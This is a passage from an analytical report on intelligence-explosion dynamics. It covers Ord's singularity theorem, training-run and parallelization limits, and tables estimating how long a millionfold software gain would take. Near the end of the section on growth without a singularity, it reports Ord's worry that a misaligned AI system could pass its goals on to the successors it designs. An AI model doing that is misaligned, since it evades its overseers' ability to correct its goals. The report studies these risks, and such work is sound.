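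The blow-up condition also limits what an estimate of r can show, because the condition depends on f at every level of A, while researchers can measure returns only over the range that software has already covered. Unless one is confident about the form of the equation, Ord would count returns above one only as some evidence for a singularity, and returns below one only as some evidence against it.

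Whether AI progress counts as faster than exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess engines have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether growth reaches infinity, as long as both scales are unbounded, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite together.

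Some scales are bounded, however. If the average time between an AI system's mistakes goes to infinity, its reliability only reaches 100%. Ord warns that the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect performance on the kinds of tasks in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience.

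### Why fixed rounds rule out a singularity

Suppose now that each AI system builds the next, and A_n is the level of software after n rounds. The rule becomes:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If every round takes the same time, no choice of f produces a singularity, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, f(A) = A² gives a singularity in the continuous model, but with rounds of fixed length A grows as a double exponential. There is also no singularity if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some positive minimum, however small.

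A singularity is still possible if the generation time T_n shrinks fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example based on Moore's Law. AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers, which makes them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. After four years they have completed infinitely many doublings.

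Ord's Singularity Theorem states the general requirement. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if:

ΣT_n converges, and ΣΔA_n diverges to infinity

A passes every finite level by a finite date exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains, ΔA_n, add up to an infinite one. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, A never exceeds some fixed finite level, even after infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and A passes every finite level before that date.

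A singularity requires both conditions, however strongly one of them is met. Ord compares two processes. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. This process has no singularity, because the total time, the sum of 1/n, diverges. In the second, the nth round adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 units of time. This process does have a singularity, because the sum of 1/n^1.01 converges.

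The second process does less well if we compare finite levels of A. If both start at A = 1, the first exceeds 10^600 after four rounds, or about two units of time. By then, A has risen by about two in the second process, which reaches its singularity after about 101 units. So we can't work out how long takeoff lasts from the theorem alone. We also need to know how short rounds can get and how much each one adds.

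Doubling times can be misleading here because they depend on both how long each round takes and how large a gain it brings. If each round brings a larger gain than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero even while each round still takes a month.

### A one-month minimum

The example below is a new calculation, not one of Ord's. It takes the law of motion with r above or below one and makes AI researchers work in rounds. During a round of length T, the same generation of researchers keeps working, and ideas get harder to find as improvements accumulate. At the end, a new generation that includes all the improvements takes over. Integrating over one round gives:

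A_(n+1)^β = A_n^β + β × θ × T × A_n^p

The table gives the time until a system with a millionfold gain is in use. As in earlier tables, p is 0.3 and the constant θ is set so that the first doubling takes eleven days in the continuous version.

| r | Continuous improvement | One-month rounds | Three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| 1 | 7.5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
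| 1.2 | 5.5 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 3.3 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 3.6 | 2.6 months | 5 months | 9 months |

Rounds add a couple of months in most rows, which is a much larger share of a short takeoff than of a long one. In the continuous version, takeoff is five times as long at r = 0.8 as at r = 3.6. It is three times as long with one-month rounds and 2.3 times as long with three-month rounds. Raising r from 2 to 3.6 no longer changes its length, because both cases need the same number of rounds.

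The minimum round time matters most when takeoff would otherwise be very fast. With p = 1 and r = 3.6, the continuous model gives a millionfold gain in 29 days. One-month rounds increase this to four months, and three-month rounds to nine. Even if ideas never got harder to find, so that r was infinite, a millionfold gain with p = 0.3 would need four one-month rounds, because the first generation can't do much more than two doublings in its month and the larger gains can't begin until the second generation is built. At this end of the range, better returns barely shorten takeoff, but halving the minimum round time would shorten it a lot.

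If the minimum time per round were very short, such as an hour, every window in the table would stay close to its continuous value, though the theorem would still rule out a singularity.

Progress in the stepped model can also be implausibly fast. At r = 3.6, the continuous version reaches infinity after 2.7 months. With one-month rounds, software has doubled about 10 times after three months, 19 times after four and 42 times after five. The fifth round alone improves it about five-million-fold, with a doubling time of just over a day. Something else, such as the effective limit, would have to stop progress well before then.

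The example assumes that each new system includes everything researchers found up to the last day of the round. It is optimistic in this respect, because developers fix many design choices at the start of a real training run and can't use later discoveries until the next one.

### How short can a round get?

Tom Davidson wrote in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that training a leading AI system took about three months at the time. A complete round takes longer. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that before the final run, the company runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data, tests which ideas work and trains models it never releases. Some of this can overlap with the previous system's training, but a new system can't start work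 until its own training ends.

Training runs for notable models have also grown longer by about 20% a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. This is weak evidence about what companies could do after full automation. Companies can get a better model simply by training for longer when software improves slowly. But if it doubled every eleven days, a three-month run would finish with algorithms that were eight doublings out of date, so companies would have a strong reason to train for less time.

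Daniel Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use some gains in training efficiency to shorten training instead of making AI more capable. Progress would then still accelerate despite the need for retraining, as in the retraining variant of Forethought's simulation, but the acceleration would be about 20% slower.

That figure assumes the pace would otherwise double with every five doublings of software, which requires fairly high returns. With the medians Forethought adopted a few months later (r = 1.2 and p = 0.3), the pace doubles only once in 20 doublings, so the one extra doubling needed to halve training time would slow acceleration by about 5%. Retraining mainly slows the fastest takeoffs. In a very aggressive case, where the pace would otherwise double with each doubling of software, it halves the rate of acceleration.

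All this assumes that companies have already shortened their training runs by the time AI takes over research. If full automation comes as a surprise, the delay is much longer. Forethought built a simple spreadsheet model in which software is already improving about ten times faster than in early 2025, but the first fully automated system took 100 days to train. The table gives the time until software reaches infinity in the model.

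| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Davidson concluded that a software explosion would probably take at least ten months unless training runs became shorter beforehand or AI improved a lot without retraining. However, part of the delay arises because the version with retraining spends half its compute on training, whereas the version without it spends all its compute on research.

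The spreadsheet also has no minimum training time. Retraining is continuous, and better algorithms add to the model's effective training at an ever faster rate, so software still reaches infinity. Ord disputes this possibility. He agrees that training times could fall for a while, and notes that Eth and Davidson don't claim they could fall forever. But he expects them to "bottom out at some unyielding finite limit", after which the generation time stops shrinking and growth can no longer be singular.

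Takeoff duration depends more on where that limit lies than on whether it exists. Shortening a three-month run to one month uses up 1.6 doublings of training efficiency, and shortening it to one day uses up 6.5. The one-day run would therefore be possible, but it would use up a third of the doublings in a millionfold gain. A larger obstacle is that many training steps must happen in order. In his accounting, Davidson assumes that companies can finish sooner by spreading the work over enough chips, and he says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't.

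Companies can also improve AI without training a new model, by writing better prompts, giving an existing model better tools, fine-tuning it or making it cheaper to run. Some of these changes take effect within days. Davidson thinks large gains of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff even if full training runs stay long.

Ord is more doubtful. He gives examples of feedback loops that take seconds (redesigning the software around a model, called its scaffold), months (designing better pre-training) and decades (replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips). The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An AI system that repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold would probably find some improvements and then run out, unless the model itself got better too.

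Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, including those for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Outsiders now mostly see release dates, which also depend on safety testing and business decisions.

### Too many researchers at once

Long training runs are only one reason a vast AI workforce might have to wait. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, examines a broader one in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that the standard law of motion can't be right to assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already billions of them.

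His example is a factory where engineers are trying to make robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone has to develop it first.

Trammell therefore adds a second quantity, parallelization technology, which determines how much research can usefully happen at the same time. In simplified form:

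effective research = the smaller of research inputs and parallelization technology

A company can raise the ceiling by developing better ways to divide up and combine work. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI systems on one project. What happens after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

| Growth of parallelization technology | Result if the standard model implies an explosion |
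|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | The same explosion |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no lasting acceleration |

Historical estimates of r do not help much in choosing between these cases. Trammell thinks the ceiling has usually risen fast enough that the main constraint was a lack of researchers. If so, the data come from a period when the ceiling rarely mattered, whereas full automation could push the workforce far above the ceiling. In Trammell's model, an r below one still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above one no longer guarantees it.

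This rough calculation of the possible delay is also new to this report. Suppose the ceiling binds from the start and doubles half as often as software does. Each doubling of software then adds half as much effective labour as it otherwise would, so r and p both fall by half. With an eleven-day first doubling and continuous improvement, a millionfold gain takes 5 months instead of 2.6 if r was 3.6 before halving, and 16 months instead of 5.5 if it was 1.2. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, so one half is only an illustration.

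The ceiling could also reduce the initial speed-up. If a company can run a million AI researchers but usefully employ only a tenth of them, the first doubling takes longer, and the whole window lengthens in proportion. But Trammell expects automation itself to raise the ceiling sharply. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and records of experiments without years of training, so many more of them could work together than people could.

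The limit on experiments may be harder to remove. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment contains computations that have to wait for earlier ones. Reducing the time this sequence takes requires a technological advance, such as faster chips. This limit is closely related to Ord's minimum generation time, since a round can't be shorter than the longest chain of steps it requires.

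Better AI could avoid part of the problem by needing fewer experiments and fewer colleagues. Trammell accepts that research taste might improve much faster in AI than in people, and that this would speed up research without adding researchers. He also thinks AI teams could eventually think more diversely than human teams, though today they are much less diverse because copies of one model tend to share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

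Researchers could measure some of this now. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work, and the experiment could then test whether better coordination tools raise that size. Researchers could also check whether most past improvements work independently. If so, they could in principle have been found simultaneously, whereas improvements that work only in combination with earlier ones probably had to come in order.

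### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord expects a minimum time per round to divide an intelligence explosion into phases. Progress starts at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the research, rounds become shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a high but steady exponential rate, and it finally slows as software approaches its limits. This sequence assumes that each round improves software by a fixed proportion. If each round made software twice as good and the shortest rounds took a month, software would at that point improve about 4,000-fold a year.

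An observer could easily mistake the accelerating phase for the start of a singularity. In Ord's example, a measure of AI grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure after t months is roughly proportional to e^(0.05t²), which eventually outpaces any exponential but stays finite at every date.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026), a podcast interview from July, Ord said that AI research by AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. One of his reasons was that AI hadn't yet shown that it could choose the right experiments and spot the important conceptual problems. That reason is somewhat weaker now, because Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing experiments in the preliminary results from August 2026, but his mathematical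 argument doesn't depend on it.

The argument also doesn't make takeoff safe. If AI made research ten times faster and never sped it up further, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Ord worries that capabilities would advance faster than safety research, and that a misaligned system could pass on its goals to the successors it designs. He also worries about large jumps between successive AI systems, because society learns from the manageable failures of weaker technology before it has to deal with stronger versions.

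A long generation time could make those jumps larger. In the example with r = 3.6 and one-month rounds, takeoff lasts about twice as long as in the continuous model, but people would see only five new systems. The fourth would still fall short of a millionfold gain, and the fifth would be millions of times beyond the fourth.

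## From uncertain returns to an uncertain window

The published estimates of r have wide margins of error, most of which include values both above and below one. Putting them all through the same calculation shows that r largely determines whether takeoff lasts a year or many decades if it is well below one, but that the initial speed-up matters much more if r is above one.

### One calculation for every estimate

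The durations below are new calculations of how long a millionfold gain (20 doublings) takes. They use the formula for constant returns, with a first doubling of eleven days (0.375 months) and p = 0.3, and assume no effective limit and a fixed stock of chips. The ranges for r are 90% intervals, except Tadepalli's, which is 95%. The Stockfish interval assumes normally distributed errors.

| Basis of the estimate | r: low, central, high | Window at low r | Window at central r | Window at high r |
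|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.58, 0.83, 1.08 | 3.6 years | 12 months | 6.5 months |
| Computer-vision papers | 0.73, 1.26, 2.09 | 17 months | 5.1 months | 3.2 months |
| Reinforcement-learning papers | 0.38, 1.2, 2.71 | 68 years | 5.5 months | 2.8 months |
| Language-model papers | 1.07, 1.89, 3.21 | 6.6 months | 3.5 months | 2.7 months |
| Language-model papers, corrected for fixed compute | 0.36, 0.63, 1.07 | 125 years | 2.5 years | 6.6 months |
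| Tadepalli's efficiency estimate | 0.45, 1.07, 2.52 | 17 years | 6.6 months | 2.9 months |

The estimates disagree much more about how long takeoff could last than about how short a high r could make it. The windows differ by only four months at the high ends of these ranges, but run from 6.6 months to more than a century at the low ends.

The effect is lopsided because a low r makes each doubling longer than the last, and the increases compound. At r = 0.4, the twentieth doubling takes about 370 times as long as the first. A high r shortens the later doublings, but only towards zero, and the first still takes eleven days.

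Forethought's simulation draws r log-uniformly between 0.4 and 3.6, so equal ratios are equally likely. In the common calculation, this distribution gives a median window of 5.5 months and an 80% range from 2.8 months to 8.7 years. The window is shorter than a year in 67% of cases, although r exceeds one in only 58%. In the 9% of cases that account for the difference, progress slows after full automation but still produces a millionfold gain within the year.

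The long end of the 80% range depends heavily on how wide the range for r is. If r could be up to ten times higher or lower than 1.2, instead of three times, the median window would stay at 5.5 months and the short end would fall only to 2.2 months, but the long end would rise from 8.7 years to about a million years. At that extreme, software progress on the existing chips would practically stop and the window would depend on how fast companies could add chips, so the million years isn't a forecast.

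### r against the initial speed-up

The initial speed-up is also very uncertain, and Forethought's range for it is 2 to 32. With r fixed at 1.2, the window is 22 months at a speed-up of 2 and six weeks at a speed-up of 32. The next table compares r and the initial speed-up, using Forethought's distributions and keeping p at 0.3. The last row treats the two as independent.

| What varies | Slowest 10% take longer than | Slowest 25% take longer than | Median | Fastest 25% take less than | Fastest 10% take less than |
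|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r only | 8.7 years | 21 months | 5.5 months | 3.2 months | 2.8 months |
| Initial speed-up only | 17 months | 11 months | 5.5 months | 2.8 months | 1.8 months |
| Both | 9.4 years | 24 months | 7.5 months | 3.0 months | 1.5 months |

Uncertainty about r produces nearly all of the very long windows. Uncertainty about the initial speed-up produces more of the very short ones, because a larger speed-up shortens every doubling, including the first.

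We can compare the two by how much each contributes to the variance in the logarithm of the window. Over Forethought's full ranges, r accounts for about three-quarters and the initial speed-up for a quarter. But if we assume r is above one, its share drops to about 13%. For someone already convinced that software progress would accelerate, the exact value of r therefore matters much less than the initial speed-up.

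The remaining inputs matter less near the median. With r at 1.2 and a speed-up of 8, raising p from 0.15 to 0.6 shortens the window from 6.4 to 4.2 months. Ending takeoff after ten doublings instead of forty shortens it from 8.3 to 3.2 months. As shown earlier, both inputs matter far more if r is low.

Finnveden ranked the inputs similarly in an analysis of Forethought's results. Finnveden considered r "somewhat more important" than the initial speed-up for the chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one, but noted that a high or low speed-up could reverse the result when r was near one. For ten years of progress in one year, the speed-up mattered less and could change the probability by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

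### What a window of weeks would require

Windows of a few weeks are possible in this model, but a high r isn't enough to produce them. The table gives the initial speed-up needed to reach a millionfold gain in a given time, with p at 0.3 and a doubling time of three months before full automation.

| r | Speed-up needed for a one-year window | Speed-up needed for a one-month window |
|---|---|---|
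| 0.4 | 349 | 4,190 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 303 |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 103 |
| 1 | 5 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 3.7 | 44 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 27 |
| 3.6 | 1.7 | 20 |
| Infinite | 1.3 | 16 |

Even if ideas never got harder to find, a one-month window would require progress to become 16 times faster at full automation, twice Forethought's median. A one-month window requires an r of at least 1.6 if the speed-up is within Forethought's range. If r and the speed-up vary independently over their ranges, about 4% of windows last less than a month, 16% less than two months and 63% less than a year.

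A higher p would make a one-month window somewhat easier to reach. At p = 0.6 and r = 3.6, the required speed-up falls from 20 to 12. A minimum time for each round of improvement would make such short windows harder to reach and could rule them out whatever r is.

A one-year window requires a much smaller speed-up, about ninefold at r = 0.8, which is close to Forethought's median. Anyone who expects takeoff to last longer than a year has to believe that r is well below one, that the initial speed-up is small, or that something outside this calculation slows progress.

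### How soon could anyone tell?

Once AI systems do all the research, people could in principle estimate r by checking whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but the change may be small. At r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling is about 3% shorter than the last, so the second takes about nine hours less than the eleven days of the first.

A change in pace is hard to measure, as the best current attempt shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The true ratio could therefore differ from the estimate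 by a factor of about 1.37 in either direction.

If observers could compare the pace at two points during takeoff with the same precision, they would need to wait until the pace had risen or fallen by a factor of 1.37. The next table, also a new calculation, shows how long that would take.

| r | Doublings until the change is detectable | Time since full automation | Whole window |
|---|---|---|---|
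| 0.6 | 2 | 4 weeks | 3.2 years |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2.6 months | 13 months |
| 0.9 | 14 | 5.9 months | 9.4 months |
| 1.1 | 17 | 5.4 months | 6.3 months |
| 1.2 | 9 | 2.9 months | 5.5 months |
| 2 | 3 | 1 month | 3.3 months |

Observers would learn that progress was accelerating only a little after the middle of takeoff if r = 1.2, and only when takeoff was nearly over if r = 1.1. Fortunately, it is hardest to tell whether r is above or below one when r is close to one, where the difference barely affects the window. A very low r affects the window most, but observers would also detect it soonest. At r = 0.6, progress would slow by more than a quarter within a month.

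These times are probably optimistic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on their assessment, long enough for software to double seven or eight times at r = 1.2. They could also compare the recent pace with about a year and a half of earlier progress. Epoch AI needed even more data, two years on each side of the change, to find that the best scores on its index had grown 90% faster since April 2024. Nobody would have that much data during a five-month takeoff.

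The choice of method also adds uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The assumed date of the change in pace can matter even more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures, reports that progress became 1.86 times as fast if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it came with Opus 4.6, the next model in the series. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress, but couldn't determine a precise rate because several curves fitted each measure well.

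Even a company with full access to its own records can struggle to tell whether it has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly wrote that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

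Observers could also easily mistake acceleration before full automation for a high r. Progress speeds up as each new AI system replaces more human labour, even if r is well below one. To avoid this mistake, observers would need to know when full automation happened, but it may not have a clear date. Chan and colleagues say that future work still needs to define an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one.

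Companies could get quicker readings than outsiders can. For example, every few days they could time how long their latest methods take to train a small model to a fixed standard. However, this would measure only one kind of efficiency at one scale. Progress could also speed up on tasks with checkable answers, where AI gets fast feedback, without speeding up on the broader abilities people associate with superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

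### Experiments and data that could narrow r

Measuring r before takeoff would help, mainly by establishing whether it is above 0.8. Showing that it is would cut the longest window for Forethought's range of r from 44 years to 13 months. Showing that r is also above one would only cut the longest window by a further 5.5 months, to 7.5 months.

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from modelling and from statistics on existing data, so they propose controlled experiments instead. One set would test how much past software progress came from better training data by combining old and new algorithms with old and new data. The results could raise or lower estimates of r. Gains from data may require human experts or slow real-world feedback, which would limit what automated researchers could add. But if those gains don't depend on how much computing power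 is used, past progress is a better guide to progress on a fixed stock of chips.

A second experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they achieve. This would help measure the weight of labour in research, which affects both r (with compute fixed) and p. Random budgets would also avoid a problem with company records, in which compute, staff and ambition all grow together. A related test would check how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones. The result would affect how much to deduct from r for fixed compute.

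Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that experiments won't fix a wrong model, and that testing methods at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading system, which few organisations could afford. In the online discussion, one reader objected that researchers should instead study the obstacles to automating real research, such as AI's limited ability to learn from small amounts of data or to keep learning on the job. Studying those obstacles would do more to help predict when full automation arrives than to estimate r.

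Some of the most useful evidence would be easy to collect because companies already have it. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. These figures would directly help estimate r and p. As shown earlier, two estimates of compute's share at OpenAI gave windows of 14 months and 12 years for the same rate of software progress.

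Cunningham and colleagues ask for several other figures that would improve estimates of r. The training compute of models released since 2024 would show how fast software is improving. Staff numbers that separate researchers from other employees would give a better measure of effort, and efficiency measurements at several scales would show how many of the gains depend on larger computers.

They also explain how these figures would fit together. Progress is a *self-sustaining acceleration* if AI systems can keep speeding it up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. The condition is:

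returns to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better software > 1

The first factor is r when all research inputs grow together. Cunningham and colleagues set it to one because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third factor is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. For the product to reach one, the second factor must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, the 15% threshold described earlier. They put its current value at about 9% per point, based on a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity over 16 points. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56.

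That result depends heavily on how fast software is improving. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, instead of threefold, the first factor rises from 1 to 2.1. The threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the product becomes 1.2, so the same formula implies that acceleration is already self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold productivity gain very likely an overestimate, so this calculation isn't good evidence that the threshold has been passed. But better data on software efficiency could reverse their conclusion without any change in how useful AI is to researchers.

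The second factor is the hardest to measure, as acknowledged in the note published by METR. If AI labour depends on both the quality of the systems and the compute that runs them, one needs to know what share of research spending goes on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that share.

### Evidence on p and the initial speed-up

Since then, AI companies have published more about how their staff use AI. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top 10% used more than $7,000. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) added a comparison of AI usage with labour costs. These figures are evidence about how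 much spending goes to AI labour, but they don't measure how much faster software improves as a result.

If a day of AI work were as useful as a day of human work, 3.1 extra days would make OpenAI's research workforce about four times as large. With p at 0.3, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. But people still direct much of this work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of the AI systems' output. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as much as these measures. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, for example, but researchers also had much more compute than in 2025.

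Other company figures mainly indicate how close full automation is. The 26% figure for research work that AI does with only high-level supervision, for instance, comes from Anthropic's September measurements. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Neither figure measures whether ideas are getting harder to find, so neither narrows the range of estimates for r. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

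OpenAI's records also include a sudden cut in compute, but it doesn't show how much an overall shortage would slow research. In August, new security restrictions on its Astra model reduced the computing power used for reinforcement learning on that class of models by 59% within a week. Researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total use barely changed.

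Estimating p requires knowing how much AI has increased research labour and how much faster overall progress has become. METR's assessment could help with the second. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Compute for experiments may still have grown faster, as Tadepalli suspects. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

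Estimates already differ on how the two parts relate. Anthropic observed a roughly fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling overall progress would require about ten times that, or a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough, and says that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. If progress doubles when labour rises 40-fold, p is about 0.19. An eightfold rise would give 0.33, and a fivefold rise 0.43. These values may be too high if labour grows by adding researchers instead of making them faster, because additional researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

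If r is 1.2 and the initial speed-up is unchanged, these values of p would alter the window by little more than a month. But p also affects the initial speed-up. If each value of p applied to the whole 900-fold increase in research labour that Forethought assumes, progress would become 3.6 times as fast using Anthropic's estimate, 9.7 times using the AI Futures Project's and 19 times using Redwood's. With r still at 1.2, the window would then be 14, 4.4 and 2.1 months respectively.
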